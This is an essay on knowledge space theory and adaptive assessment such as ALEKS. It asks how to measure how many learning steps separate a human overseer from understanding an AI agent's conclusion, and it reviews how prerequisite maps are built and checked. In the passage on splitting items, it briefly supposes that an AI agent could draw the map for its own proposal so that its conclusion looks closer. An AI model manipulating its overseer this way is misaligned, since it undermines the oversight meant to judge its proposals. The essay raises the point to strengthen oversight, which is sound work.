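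A set of rules like this forms an and/or graph, in which an "and" node requires all of several other nodes and an "or" node requires any one of them. *Revisiting the Complexity of And/Or Graph Solution* (da Silva, Protti and Souza, 2012) studies how to find the solution to such a graph with the lowest total weight. Sahni showed in 1974 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

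In a graph where no two branches share a node, a computer can work upwards in a single pass, adding the step counts at every "and" and taking the smallest at every "or". The problem becomes difficult when one item can serve several branches, because this method no longer works.

For example, suppose an agent's conclusion rests on four claims. To follow each claim, the overseer must first learn either a technique specific to that claim or basic probability, which works for all four. For any single claim, either option adds one step. If she decides claim by claim, she may learn four techniques, the four claims and the conclusion, which is nine steps. Learning probability instead reduces the total to six. The best choice is obvious here, but with hundreds of overlapping choices, the best option for each depends on all the others.

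da Silva and colleagues turned this into a proof using a classic problem, called vertex cover. Given a network of points joined by lines, it asks for the smallest set of points that touches every line. Let each point be a background item, let each line be a topic that requires either of its two end points, and let the target require every topic. These rules define a learning space, and the fewest steps from knowing nothing to the target are

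1 + the number of topics + the size of the smallest set of points

Any quick method for finding the fewest steps would therefore also quickly solve vertex cover, which is NP-hard. The proof uses only two alternatives for each topic, so the problem is NP-hard even with that limit.

The same obstacle appears in directed hypergraphs, where one arrow can start from several nodes at once. Johnson (2018), in *Deciding the Closure of Inconsistent Rooted Triples is NP-Complete*, describes earlier proofs that deciding whether there is a route with at most a given number of arrows is NP-complete. This holds even when no arrow has more than three nodes at either end.

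Listing every atom makes the count easy for one target but not for several. If the topics in the vertex cover construction are the targets, each has only two atoms, but choosing among them is as hard as before. *On the shelling antimatroids of split graphs* (2015) uses nearly the same construction to show that finding the state with the greatest total weight is NP-hard even when all the atoms are listed.

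Checking the rules is also difficult. *Complexity Results for Implication Bases of Convex Geometries* (2022) proves that deciding whether a set of rules defines a convex geometry is co-NP-complete. The complements of the states in a learning space form a convex geometry, so mapmakers with a large set of rules may be unable to confirm that the axioms behind the formula hold.

These results concern the worst case, and an overseer often doesn't need an exact answer. Da Silva and colleagues point out that the depth-like version of the problem, finding how soon a task could finish if its parts ran in parallel, is easy to solve and gives a lower bound. The single-pass method gives an upper bound because it counts a shared item every time it appears. For the conclusion with four claims, the bounds are three and nine, and the true answer is six.

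Short distances are also easier to compute. da Silva and colleagues proved that the problem becomes manageable when both the permitted total and the number of alternatives of equal weight at each choice are small. If every item has at most two alternative rules, a search for a route of ten steps or fewer checks at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. An overseer with time to learn ten things can therefore find out whether ten are enough, and if they aren't, she seldom needs the exact number.

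### Splitting an item changes the distance

Item size is a more serious problem for the count than computing time. A mapmaker could replace item b, multiplying two binomials, with three smaller items, such as multiplying the pairs of terms, handling the signs and collecting like terms. A student who can do none of these would then be three steps from multiplying binomials instead of one. Every route through b would be two steps longer, although the student and the algebra are the same.

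Splitting can also change which route looks shortest. From {a, g, h, i}, item f is three steps away through either b or j. If the mapmaker splits b into three items, the route through j is then two steps shorter than the route through b. Splitting j instead has the opposite effect. An AI agent that draws the map for its own proposal could make the conclusion look closer by using large items.

One remedy is to standardize the size of an item. ALEKS is designed to make all instances of one item equally difficult, but different items still vary in difficulty. Among the 500 most-used items in its Algebra I course, the median success rate when students tried to learn an item was 86 percent, while 14 items had rates below 60 percent. A mapmaker could test each item on novices and split any that took more than, say, one practice session. This would make the steps more even for people like those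 novices, but someone with more background may still take in several items at once.

Another remedy is to weight each item by the minutes it takes to learn:

least time from K to q = the minimum, over all atoms A of q, of the total minutes for the items in A \ K

The proof still works if each item takes the same time on every route. Splitting an item no longer changes any distance, provided that the times of the parts add up to the time of the whole, as when b takes 45 minutes and each of its three parts takes 15. The weights can also reverse a recommendation. Suppose that j takes 90 minutes and that a and b take 30 each. From {c, g}, the five-step route to f is then half an hour faster than the four-step route.

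However, the assumption that an item takes a fixed time to learn is doubtful. A student who comes to f through graphing integer functions has already practiced graphing, and may learn f faster than one who comes to it through binomials. Learning times also vary between people. But a researcher can measure minutes, whereas the number of items in a subject depends on how someone chose to divide it.

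The simplest remedy is to compare distances only within one map. This rules out using counts from separate maps to claim that a medical decision is twice as far from an overseer as a budget decision. Items within a map can still differ in size, so one candidate for the overseer's job may lack two large items while another lacks three small ones. Their order is certain only if one has mastered everything the other has, because then no way of splitting or weighting the items can put her further from the target. In most pairs, though, each candidate will know something the other does not.

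Using minutes is the best of these remedies when someone has measured them. If no one has, an overseer should ask for the list of missing items as well as the count, to see whether a step is a single definition or a month of algebra.

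## Where prerequisite maps come from

An overseer's measure of explanatory distance is only as accurate as the prerequisite map used to calculate it. If the map includes knowledge states that never occur in real people, the distance can come out too short, and if it leaves out states that do occur, the distance can come out too long. People have built these maps from teachers' judgments, students' answers, textbooks and language models, and some have checked their maps much more carefully than others.

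### Questions for expert teachers

No teacher could go through the possible knowledge states one by one, since even 24 problems have 16,777,216 subsets. Around 1990, Koppen and Müller developed QUERY, a procedure in which the teacher answers questions about failures instead. The teacher imagines a student who has just failed every item in some set A and says whether, leaving aside careless errors and lucky guesses, this student is practically certain to fail item q as well. A "yes" rules out every set that contains q but no item from A, because a student in that state would fail all of A and still solve q.

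Falmagne and colleagues work through an example with an imaginary expert and five problems:

1. Multiplying whole numbers
2. Multiplying decimals
3. Multiplying fractions
4. Finding a percentage of a number
5. Solving a word problem about three people's ages

At the start, any of the 32 subsets could be a state. The expert says no when asked whether failing problem 1 guarantees failing problem 2, 3 or 4. She says yes for problem 5, which rules out the eight subsets that contain 5 but not 1. Her answers also make some later questions unnecessary. For example, failing 5 can't guarantee failing 2, because then failing 1 would guarantee failing 5 and therefore 2, which she has already denied.

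Questions about one failed problem at a time leave 18 subsets, including three false states. One of these is {2}. In this example, anyone who can multiply decimals can also multiply whole numbers or fractions, but not necessarily both. When asked whether a student who lacks one of those two skills will also fail at decimals, the expert therefore says no, and says yes only if the student lacks both. Two questions about pairs remove the three false states and leave 15. The expert reaches this result at the twentieth question, and nine more questions confirm that no other subsets should be removed.

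For m items there are m(2ᵐ⁻¹ − 1) possible questions, leaving out those with obvious answers. The table shows how quickly they multiply.

| Items | Questions about one failed item | Questions about two failed items | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 30 | 75 |
| 24 | 552 | 6,072 | about 201 million |
| 650 | 421,850 | about 137 million | about 10¹⁹⁸ |

Inferring some answers from others makes the work manageable for small domains. When Falmagne and colleagues used QUERY on 24 high school algebra problems, their expert had to answer only 196 of the 552 questions about single failures, which left 949 possible states. Continuing to the end reduced these to 312, and the expert spent about seven hours in total. If the expert had stopped at 949 and the answers were right, the structure would still have contained every true state, so distances in it could have been too short but not too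 long.

A mistaken yes has the opposite effect. At the start, one yes about a single failed item rules out a quarter of all subsets, and nothing later in the procedure restores them, so two teachers who disagree about that question disagree about a quarter of the possible states. Falmagne and colleagues warned that a teacher's idea of "practically certain" may change over several days of questioning, and that different experts would almost certainly produce different structures.

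Kambouri, Koppen and colleagues (1994), in *Knowledge assessment*, used QUERY with human experts. *A Practical Procedure to Build a Knowledge Structure* later cited several experiments showing the limits of relying on experts alone in realistic conditions, and named very high sensitivity as one source of difficulty. An overseer whose map comes from a single teacher would do well to get a second opinion on the arrows her count depends on.

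### Failure rates in place of experts

ALEKS combines teachers' judgments with students' results. Doignon and Falmagne report that teachers give useful answers to questions about one failed item but less reliable answers about two or more. The mapmakers therefore begin with questions about single failures, which give a plain prerequisite graph. If the teachers are right, the structure built from this graph contains all the true states and possibly a very large number of false ones. Schools can still use it, probably because each false state is close to a true one.

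Once enough students have taken assessments based on this structure, their answers replace the teachers'. For items r, t and q, a program finds the students who failed both r and t and calculates what share of them also failed q. It treats the result as a yes if the share exceeds a chosen threshold θ:

P(student fails q | student fails r and t) > θ

Suppose 10,000 students failed both r and t, and 9,800 of them also failed q. The rate is 0.98, which counts as a yes if the threshold is 0.95.

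The program can't act on every yes, because deleting states may break learning smoothness. For example, suppose learners can reach the state {a, c} only by mastering a and then c. If the data suggest that anyone who fails both c and d will also fail a, accepting this would delete {a}, and learners would then have to master a and c at once to reach {a, c}. The program has to set such an answer aside, but it may be able to use it later if other deletions have made it harmless.

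For subjects with several hundred items, including Beginning Algebra, Doignon and Falmagne report that the questions about pairs removed 99 percent of the false states. Falmagne co-founded the company behind ALEKS, and nobody has an independent list of the true states to check this number against. It is good evidence that pair questions greatly shrink a structure, but weaker evidence that the remaining states are the right ones. By 2015 the ALEKS team had not yet asked questions about three failed items, which would have taken a lot of work.

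A high failure rate can also mean that an item is hard. If q is unrelated to r and t, and 97 percent of all students fail q, about 97 percent of those who fail r and t will fail q too. With a threshold of 0.95, the program would record a dependency that doesn't exist. A mapmaker can catch this error by looking at the students who passed r or t. If they do no better on q, r and t are unlikely to be prerequisites for q.

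Student answers can also test a map that experts have drawn. *Using knowledge space theory to compare expected and real knowledge spaces* (2018) did this for stoichiometry, the part of chemistry about the quantities of substances in a reaction. The researchers built one structure by analyzing how the problems are solved and another from students' test answers. The two agreed reasonably well but not completely. Such a disagreement could mean that the experts were wrong about the prerequisites or that the students had gaps in their learning.

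Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, made a much larger comparison. They took 480 concepts and their dependencies from New York State's mathematics standards, and used a language model to label 4,118 questions with the concepts involved. They then used the records of 18,066 students to calculate, for each question a student answered correctly, what share of its prerequisite questions the student had also answered correctly. They reported an overall share of 72.7 percent.

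This result is weak support for the map, though Cui and colleagues take it as a sign that students follow the dependencies. The students' overall accuracy was 79.6 percent, so a similar share of the prerequisites would have been correct even if the dependencies meant nothing. Labeling errors may be part of the reason, since a manual check found that the model had labeled only 317 of 400 questions correctly. The questions had also been translated into English, so the students may have followed a curriculum quite unlike New York's.

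### Telling dependence from teaching order

In another study, Falmagne and colleagues asked people an extra question and predicted their answers from their assessed knowledge states. The average correlation between predicted and actual answers was about 0.67. This is respectable, but a map can predict answers well and still be wrong about what people have to learn.

Suppose every school teaches Roman numerals in third grade and long division in fourth. Almost nobody will know long division without knowing Roman numerals, so a program that uses only test answers will find a strong dependency. An adult who used the resulting map to learn long division would have to begin with Roman numerals. A tutoring system can reinforce the mistake if it offers students only the items that its map marks as ready to learn, because the students will learn in that order and their later answers will appear to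 confirm the map.

An experiment can test whether learning B depends on knowing A or whether people just usually learn A first. The researcher finds people who know neither A nor B, teaches A to a randomly chosen half, and then gives everyone the same lesson on B. Random assignment makes quick learners unlikely to distort the result, as they may have in Gagné's study of positive and negative numbers. The table gives three possible results, with invented numbers and 100 people in each group.

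| Learned B after being taught A | Learned B without A | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | People need A to learn B from this lesson |
| 80 | 45 | A helps, but many people can do without it |
| 80 | 78 | Courses teach A first out of habit |

If 45 people learn B without A, a prerequisite graph can't show this well, because the arrow from A to B is either there or not. An overseer in a hurry might skip A and accept that B could take her longer. Even when almost everyone who skips A fails to learn B, the cause could be the lesson. A teacher who explains B using the vocabulary of A creates a prerequisite that a different explanation would avoid.

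With 40 people in each group, such an experiment takes 80 people per arrow, so testing all 3,581 arrows in one recent map of school mathematics would take 286,480 people. For a single decision, though, a mapmaker could test only the doubtful arrows on the overseer's shortest route, and there may be only a few of those.

### Prerequisites from text and links

Test answers are available only for subjects that many people have studied. For other subjects, researchers have tried to find prerequisites in written material. Bogdan's *Atom Learning Model (ALM)* (2026) lists several early methods. In 2015, Liang and colleagues inferred the order of concepts from how Wikipedia articles refer to one another. Wang and colleagues extracted concepts and their prerequisites together from textbooks in 2016, and Roy and colleagues used online course materials in 2019. Bai and colleagues surveyed this work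 in 2025.

The Wikipedia method relies on articles about advanced topics referring to basic ones much more often than the reverse. Suppose that 30 of 40 articles related to positive predictive value link to the article on conditional probability, while 2 of 40 articles related to conditional probability link to the one on positive predictive value. A simple score would be the difference between the two shares, 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70, which suggests that conditional probability comes first.

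This is a sensible guide to definitions. But the health board's chair didn't need conditional probability to judge the scan, and counting links wouldn't show that. Textbooks have a similar weakness, because a program that relies on chapter order will learn the order in which the author chose to teach.

### Language models as mapmakers

Bogdan's own map covers two English mathematics qualifications, GCSE and Further Mathematics. He is an undergraduate who works for the company that runs the system, so he has an interest in its success. Language models read 757 pages of course material and extracted 1,934 items, each meant to be a single step. Bogdan calls these items atoms, but they are not the atoms of knowledge space theory. One model listed the skills on each page, another checked for near duplicates, and a third searched the other items for each one's prerequisites. The map has 3,581 prerequisite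 links and another 1,035 links that show which items a learner could derive from others.

Reading the pages cost £55, but building the whole map cost between £615 and £1,230. Most of the money went on connecting the items to one another and to the syllabus, because each new item has to be compared with everything already on the map. Expert labor would cost much more, but the process was not very stable. The models produced 85 items from one reading of the same 35 pages and 96 from another. A cleanup between the two courses removed 903 entries, or 39 percent of what the models had built by then, and left no record of what happened to about 870 of them.

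The finished graph also contained three loops. In one, evaluating a power required evaluating a root, which required evaluating a power. Each link looks reasonable on its own, so a model that processes one item at a time can't detect the loop. A standard algorithm finds such loops quickly, but someone has to decide whether to merge the items or drop a link.

Bogdan tested the links with data from two schools, where 373 children used the system for seven weeks. He made 20 versions of the map that kept its shape but attached the links to the wrong items. The real map predicted the children's answers better than all 20. If the links were no better than random, this would happen about once in 21 tries, so they probably contain some real information. But no teacher or subject specialist has checked any of the links. Also, 98.1 percent of the scored questions involved chains of only one or two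 steps, so the study provides almost no evidence about long chains, which an overseer far from a conclusion would depend on most.

Cheng, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG-Induced Dual Knowledge Structure Graphs for Personalized Learning Path Recommendation*, start with even less, only the names of the concepts. A language model writes an explanation of each concept, another criticizes it, and the explanation is rewritten until it is good enough. From these texts, a model then draws two graphs, one of prerequisites and one of similar concepts that learners may confuse. They include the rewriting step because language models tend to invent links.

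Cheng and colleagues report that their system recommends better learning paths than earlier methods. But they tested it on simulated learners, whose progress a program predicted. Their results therefore don't show that any particular prerequisite link is right, or that a person would need the items on a recommended path.

Steiner and Hochweber (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory*, tested language models against an existing map. They used four prerequisite graphs for linear functions from a Swiss secondary school project, with 23 tasks and 50 knowledge states in total. For each state, they computed the outer fringe, the tasks a student could learn next. They asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to name those tasks. An answer counted as correct only if it included every task in the outer fringe and no others.

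Each model received every state with four prompts and the tasks listed in two orders, which gave 2,400 responses. The table shows how often the models recovered the exact set.

| Information in the prompt | Exact set recovered |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the tasks | 61.3% |
| The same descriptions, with an instruction to work out the prerequisites first | 62.8% |
| Descriptions and the correct prerequisite graph | 96.3% |
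| Descriptions and a list of all the knowledge states | 98.2% |

Telling the models to work out the prerequisites first made no clear difference to accuracy, which rose by 1.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −3.2 to 6.3). On the tasks about slope, accuracy fell from 36.4 to 25.8 percent with this instruction, but it rose to 98.5 percent when the models received the graph. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored lowest with descriptions alone, at 51 percent, but made no mistakes with the graph. Claude Fable 5 scored highest with descriptions alone, at 76 percent. So the models could follow the Swiss project's graph almost perfectly when they were given it, but they couldn't reliably reconstruct it themselves.

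The score of 61.3 percent also slightly overstates how well the models did. In four of the 50 states the student has already mastered every task, and the models always answered correctly that there was nothing left to learn. Without those four states the score falls to about 58 percent. About one answer in seven also changed when the tasks appeared in a different order, though some of this may be random variation between runs.

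With descriptions alone, about a fifth of the tasks in an average answer were not in the outer fringe, probably because the model missed a prerequisite. That would make an overseer's distance too short. The average answer also left out about an eighth of the tasks that were in the fringe, probably because the model added a prerequisite that doesn't exist, which would make the distance too long. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out for any one person.

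Steiner and Hochweber are cautious about generalizing their results, because each graph had at most seven tasks, all of them came from one area of mathematics, and none allowed alternative prerequisites. They also scored models against a single curriculum, and they note that some dependencies in a curriculum reflect only its teaching sequence. A model that left out such a link would lose points even if it was right about what students need. The high scores with the graph have little practical value by themselves, because an ordinary program can compute the outer fringe from a graph without error.

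The benchmark scores next steps, not whole maps, so it doesn't show how accurate a longer count would be. If a route depends on 20 links, and each independently has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36 percent.

The problems a language model can solve are a poor guide to what a person would have to learn first. Cui and colleagues tested eight models and found that they often solved a question but failed its prerequisites. Worked examples of related concepts did not help the models answer questions that depended on those concepts.

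### Maps for fields without a curriculum

Bogdan could work from textbooks, and Steiner and Hochweber from a Swiss school project, but an AI agent may ask for a decision in a field that has no settled course of study. Volunteers have tried to map such fields by hand. In 2013, the machine learning researchers Colorado Reed and Roger Grosse started Metacademy, a free website that covers mainly machine learning and the mathematics behind it. A reader who looks up a concept gets a graph of its prerequisites and can tick off the ones she knows and follow links to material on the rest. This is very close to what an overseer needs, but the arrows in the graph depend on the contributors' judgment.

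Yudkowsky, whose essay on inferential distance opened this subject, helped build a more ambitious site called Arbital. Its pages listed their "requisites", what a reader had to understand first. Its guide to Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities, asked readers about their background and chose a route to suit them. Building routes for different readers means writing several explanations of the same idea, which takes far more work than mapping its prerequisites. The project wound down in 2017, and LessWrong later took over its pages.

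A program can extract a much larger map from the mathematics library mathlib. Its contributors write definitions and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The library contains more than 200,000 theorems, and the program can list exactly which earlier results each proof uses. The graph has no loops, because Lean accepts a proof only if everything it relies on comes before it.

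These arrows show only logical dependence, however. For example, mathlib constructs the real numbers from Cauchy sequences, which are sequences of fractions whose terms get closer and closer together. Almost every theorem about real numbers therefore depends on Cauchy sequences, although children learn to use decimals without hearing of them. Counting everything a theorem depends on in mathlib would greatly overstate how much a person has to learn.

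Formal proofs could also shorten an overseer's route. If an agent supports a claim with a proof that Lean has checked, she can trust that the theorem is true without following the proof. She still needs to understand the definitions in the theorem's statement, because Lean doesn't check whether the theorem answers the question she has to decide.

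## Finding out what a person already knows

An overseer can count the steps to a conclusion only if she knows where she starts. Gagné could test his seven learners on all nine skills, but few people would answer questions on all 314 items in the ALEKS college placement course. An adaptive assessment needs fewer questions because each one is chosen based on the earlier answers, and the rest of the knowledge state is inferred from the structure.

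### Questions, answers and probabilities

In the procedure that Doignon and Falmagne describe, a computer program begins by giving every knowledge state a probability. The probabilities can reflect how common each state was among past students, or they can all be equal if there are no past results. The chance that the person has mastered an item q is then the total probability of the states that contain q:

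P(q) = the sum of P(K) over all states K that contain q

Under the half-split rule, the program asks about the item that the person is closest to 50 percent likely to know, and chooses at random if several items tie. A question about an item that the person almost certainly knows would add little information, because the program can already predict the answer.

After a person answers a question q, the program multiplies the probability of every state that fits the answer by a number greater than 1. The states that fit are those containing q if the answer was right, and those without q if it was wrong. The program then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

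The program uses a multiplier to make the states that don't fit an answer less likely, so later answers can make them more likely again. If it deleted those states instead, one careless error would permanently rule out the person's true state.

In the 2021 study of ALEKS data by Cosyn, Uzun, Doble and Matayoshi, the multipliers are about 35 for a right answer, 5 for a wrong answer and 50 for "I don't know". A right answer counts for more than a wrong one because lucky guesses are rare in ALEKS, whereas careless errors are common. If we ignore the "I don't know" button, Bayes' rule implies that the other two multipliers suit people who slip on about 20 percent of the questions they know how to answer and guess the right answer to about 2 percent of the others.

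The figure for slips agrees with a direct estimate. Cosyn, Doble and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing Mathematical Knowledge in a Learning Space*, looked at students who happened to get the same item twice in one assessment. Assuming that nobody guesses correctly, they used this formula:

careless-error rate = (number right once) / (number right once + 2 × number right twice)

Suppose that 640 students answer an item correctly both times and 320 answer it correctly only once. The careless error rate is then 320 / (320 + 2 × 640) = 0.2. Students who fail both times aren't counted, so the formula works even if many of them have never learned the item. Across 143 items in elementary school mathematics, the median rate was 19 percent.

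The procedure also assumes that people learn nothing during the test. A related method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, drops this assumption so that it can track how a person learns a skill through repeated practice.

### Three questions about subtraction

Gagné's six subtraction skills, A to F, have only eight knowledge states, so we can follow an assessment by hand. At the start, each state has a probability of 1/8. The chance that a child has mastered a skill is therefore 0.875 for A, 0.625 for B and C, 0.375 for D, 0.25 for E and 0.125 for F.

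The chances for B, C and D are equally close to 0.5. Suppose the program happens to pick D (borrowing once), and the child gets it wrong. The chances for B and C fall to 0.464, which is still closer to 0.5 than the chance for any other skill. The program picks B, and the child gets it right. C is now the closest, at 0.606, and she gets that right too. The table shows the probability of each state at each step, using the multipliers 35 and 5.

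| State | Start | After D wrong | After B right | After C right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0.125 | 0.179 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| {A} | 0.125 | 0.179 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| {A, B} | 0.125 | 0.179 | 0.372 | 0.017 |
| {A, C} | 0.125 | 0.179 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| {A, B, C} | 0.125 | 0.179 | 0.372 | 0.603 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 0.125 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.121 |
| {A, B, C, D, E} | 0.125 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.121 |
| all six skills | 0.125 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.121 |

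{A, B, C} is now the most likely state. But the three states that contain D still have a combined probability of 0.362, because the child may have made a careless error on the first question. D is again the skill whose probability is closest to 0.5, so the program gives her a new problem of the same type. A right answer would raise the probability that she has mastered D to 0.95, and a wrong one would lower it to 0.10.

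### Too many states for thirty questions

If every answer were reliable and eliminated half of the states, three questions would identify one state out of eight. The College Placement course has 10²³ states, or roughly 2⁷⁷, so if they were all equally likely, the program could need 77 reliable answers. ALEKS stops at 30 questions to avoid overwhelming students, and one is the unscored extra problem.

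Twenty-nine questions with three possible responses (right, wrong and "I don't know") allow about 69 trillion combinations of answers, far fewer than the 10²³ states. ALEKS can therefore only approximate a person's state. Past results help by showing which states are common. Uzun and Doble found that predictions improved very little after the tenth question.

Even so, Doble and colleagues counted 729,398 different knowledge states among the 742,851 students who took the placement assessment. An overseer's degree or job title is therefore unlikely to show which items she lacks.

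The number of states also limits computation. The basic procedure works for up to about 50 items, but beyond that a computer has too many probabilities to update between questions. ALEKS divides a large course into groups of items, each a cross-section of the whole, and projects the learning space onto each group. It then assesses the groups in parallel, always asking the most informative question from any of them.

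An answer about an item in one group should also change the probabilities in the others. The program does this by temporarily adding the item to each of the other groups. For example, suppose one group contains the subtraction skills A and D, and another contains E. The first group has three states, ∅, {A} and {A, D}, each with a probability of 1/3. Adding E splits {A, D} into two equally likely states, one with E and one without. If the child answers E correctly, the program multiplies the probability of the state with E by 35. After the program rescales the probabilities and removes E, the probability that the child has mastered D has risen from 0.33 to 0.90.

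A newer version of ALEKS uses a neural network, a program that learns patterns from past answers, to estimate the chance that a student knows each item. The network can use patterns across many items, whereas knowledge structures mostly record dependencies between two or three. It is designed so that a student should not appear more likely to know an item than any of its prerequisites.

McGraw Hill compared the two versions in a trial from December 2021 to February 2022 that randomly assigned whole classes to one or the other. In middle school mathematics, the new version credited students with about 5 percent more items on average. Students answered 79.2 percent of these items correctly, compared with 78.8 percent for the old version, so crediting more items did not reduce accuracy.

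### How accurate the assessment is

Uzun, Doble and their co-authors, all employees of ALEKS's owner, also checked the program's predictions against the extra problems from the 2.8 million College Placement assessments. One of their measures is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. If one extra problem is picked at random from those that students answered correctly and another from those they did not, the AUROC is the chance that the program gave the first a higher probability than the second. ALEKS scored 0.889, where random predictions would score 0.5 and perfect ones 1.

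They also counted every probability of at least 0.5 as a prediction that the student would answer correctly, and 81.4 percent of these yes-or-no predictions were right. Students answered 50.9 percent of the extra problems correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been little better than tossing a coin.

At the end of an assessment, the program typically classifies an item as known if the probability that the person knows it is above 80 percent, as unknown if that probability is below 20 percent, and as uncertain otherwise. In *An Evaluation of a Placement Assessment for an Adaptive Learning System*, Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues report the same figures for 116,276 assessments with a version for schools that uses the neural network and asks at most 16 questions.

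| Program's judgment | College: share of items | College: answered correctly | School: share of items | School: answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 47.4% | 83.8% | 42.4% | 83.4% |
| Unknown | 35.8% | 10.2% | 33.6% | 8.4% |
| Uncertain | 16.8% | 44.9% | 24.0% | 42.2% |

The school version also had an AUROC of 0.889. It left more items uncertain, perhaps because it asks fewer questions, although the students and the material also differed.

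Students got about 16 percent of the "known" items wrong. Careless errors could explain nearly all of these wrong answers, but some of the students may never have mastered the item, and we can't tell from the figures how many. Lucky guesses are rare, so most students who answered an "unknown" item correctly probably did know it.

The predictions were worst for the easiest items. Nearly everyone knows these, so a wrong answer is often a slip, and the program has trouble identifying the few people who don't know them. Gaps in an overseer's elementary knowledge may therefore be hard to detect.

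### How errors change the step count

ALEKS leaves uncertain items out of the knowledge state. Uzun and Doble think it plausible that students know about half of them, which would mean that an average College Placement result omits about 26 items the student has mastered. This does little harm in a tutoring system, because ALEKS requires less practice on uncertain items and the student soon gets credit for the ones she knows. In an estimate made for an overseer, however, every such item on her route adds an unnecessary step.

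The opposite error leaves out a step the person needs. A right answer raises the probability of every state that contains the item, so the program also credits the person with the item's prerequisites. If the map is wrong about those prerequisites, the credit is wrong too. For example, the health board's chair might work out a positive predictive value from a tally of 100,000 people without knowing conditional probability. If the map lists conditional probability as a prerequisite, the program will conclude that she knows it, and an agent that relies on the result will leave it out of its explanation.

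Suppose a conclusion has nine unavoidable prerequisites and the overseer has mastered five of them. She is five steps away, counting the four missing prerequisites and the conclusion itself. The table shows what happens if the assessment contains errors.

| Mistake | Prerequisites listed as missing | Steps reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 |
| It omits two items she knows | 6 | 7 |
| It credits her with one item she lacks | 3 | 4 |
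| Both | 5 | 6 |

With both mistakes, the count is only one step too high, but the list includes two items she could skip and omits one she needs. The omission is probably the more dangerous mistake, since she will quickly notice a familiar item but may never notice a missing one.

Students answered items in the first inner layer correctly only about 70 percent of the time. These items need particular care because an explanation that starts at the edge of what an overseer knows is likely to depend on them.

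Doble and colleagues simulated a second assessment for each of their 742,851 students to estimate how much the results vary by chance. The typical error in the number of mastered items ranged from about 10 to 29 of the 314 items (3.3 to 9.1 percent) and was greatest for students who had mastered 60 to 70 percent of the course. Many of these items would be irrelevant to a particular target, so the error in a single distance should usually be smaller. However, they treated each student's first result as correct, so the simulation could not reveal errors in the map.

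An overseer can avoid some of these problems because she doesn't need to know her whole knowledge state. If a conclusion depends on 20 items, she can answer one question on each, which is still fewer questions than ALEKS asks. She can try a second question on any item she fails. If she makes careless errors 19 percent of the time, the chance that she fails both questions on an item she knows is less than 4 percent.

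### Why asking people is a poor substitute

People are much less reliable when they rate their general understanding of how something works than when they say they can't solve a specific problem. Asking the overseer what she understands would be quicker than testing her, but the answer would be less reliable for this reason. ALEKS does rely on self-report about specific problems, and the "I don't know" button that students press when they can't solve one has the largest multiplier of all.

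*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people overestimate how well they understand how things work. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the mechanisms.

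Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found it was greater for mechanisms than for movie plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Other researchers have since found it in experts and children. An overseer may be especially prone to it, because judging an agent's proposal often requires understanding why an action would lead to a result.

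One explanation is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* reports that people rate their understanding lower when the question is clearly about the mechanism. The health board's chair may feel that she understands the scan because she knows what happens to a patient after a positive result, without understanding why most positive results are wrong.

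*Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* reports a similar gap for scientific topics in a survey of several countries. Over 70 percent of participants said they could explain climate change, but only 41 percent could identify the correct ones among three definitions and three explanations. The gap was much smaller for healthy nutrition, where over 70 percent said they could explain it and at least 63 percent chose correctly. Because overconfidence varies by topic, an assessor can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's rating.

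Asking the overseer to explain the proposal would be better than asking her to rate her understanding of it, but a drop in her confidence afterwards would not show what she is missing. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that explaining one thing can also expose a person's illusion of understanding something unrelated. A lower rating may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence, and not the discovery of specific gaps, as researchers had long assumed. An assessor would still have to examine the explanation itself to find the missing items.

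She is also unlikely to change her mind about the proposal just because she has failed to explain it. Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people became less extreme about a policy after trying to explain how it worked. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three failed attempts to repeat this result, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. These failures concern political attitudes and don't cast doubt on the illusion itself.

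An explanation can make overconfidence worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding just after they hear an explanation. The same may happen with explanations of AI systems. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a system after reading explanations of its behavior, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also be overconfident because they believe they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

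*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many participants, especially those who knew little about the technology, took ChatGPT's explanations as somewhat faithful accounts of how it reached its answers. Other research has found that such explanations are often unfaithful, and users have no reliable way to check whether a given one is faithful.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether explanations written by language models helped people learn a strategy. Other language models rated the explanations highly, but people who read them did no better than people who worked the strategy out alone. Short explanations by experts did help learners who had performed well at the start. These comparisons between subgroups were exploratory, so they need repeating. Neither study used Rozenblit and Keil's before-and-after ratings, so neither shows how large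 the illusion is when a language model writes the explanation.

Giving the chair a new problem is a better check of her understanding than asking her to rate it. After the agent has explained its proposal, the board could describe a different test, for a disease that affects 1 percent of people. This test detects 80 percent of cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy people. The board could then ask her what share of the flagged people have the disease. If she works out that it is about 7.5 percent, she can use the idea. If she says 80 percent, she is still missing a step, even if she feels she understood the explanation.

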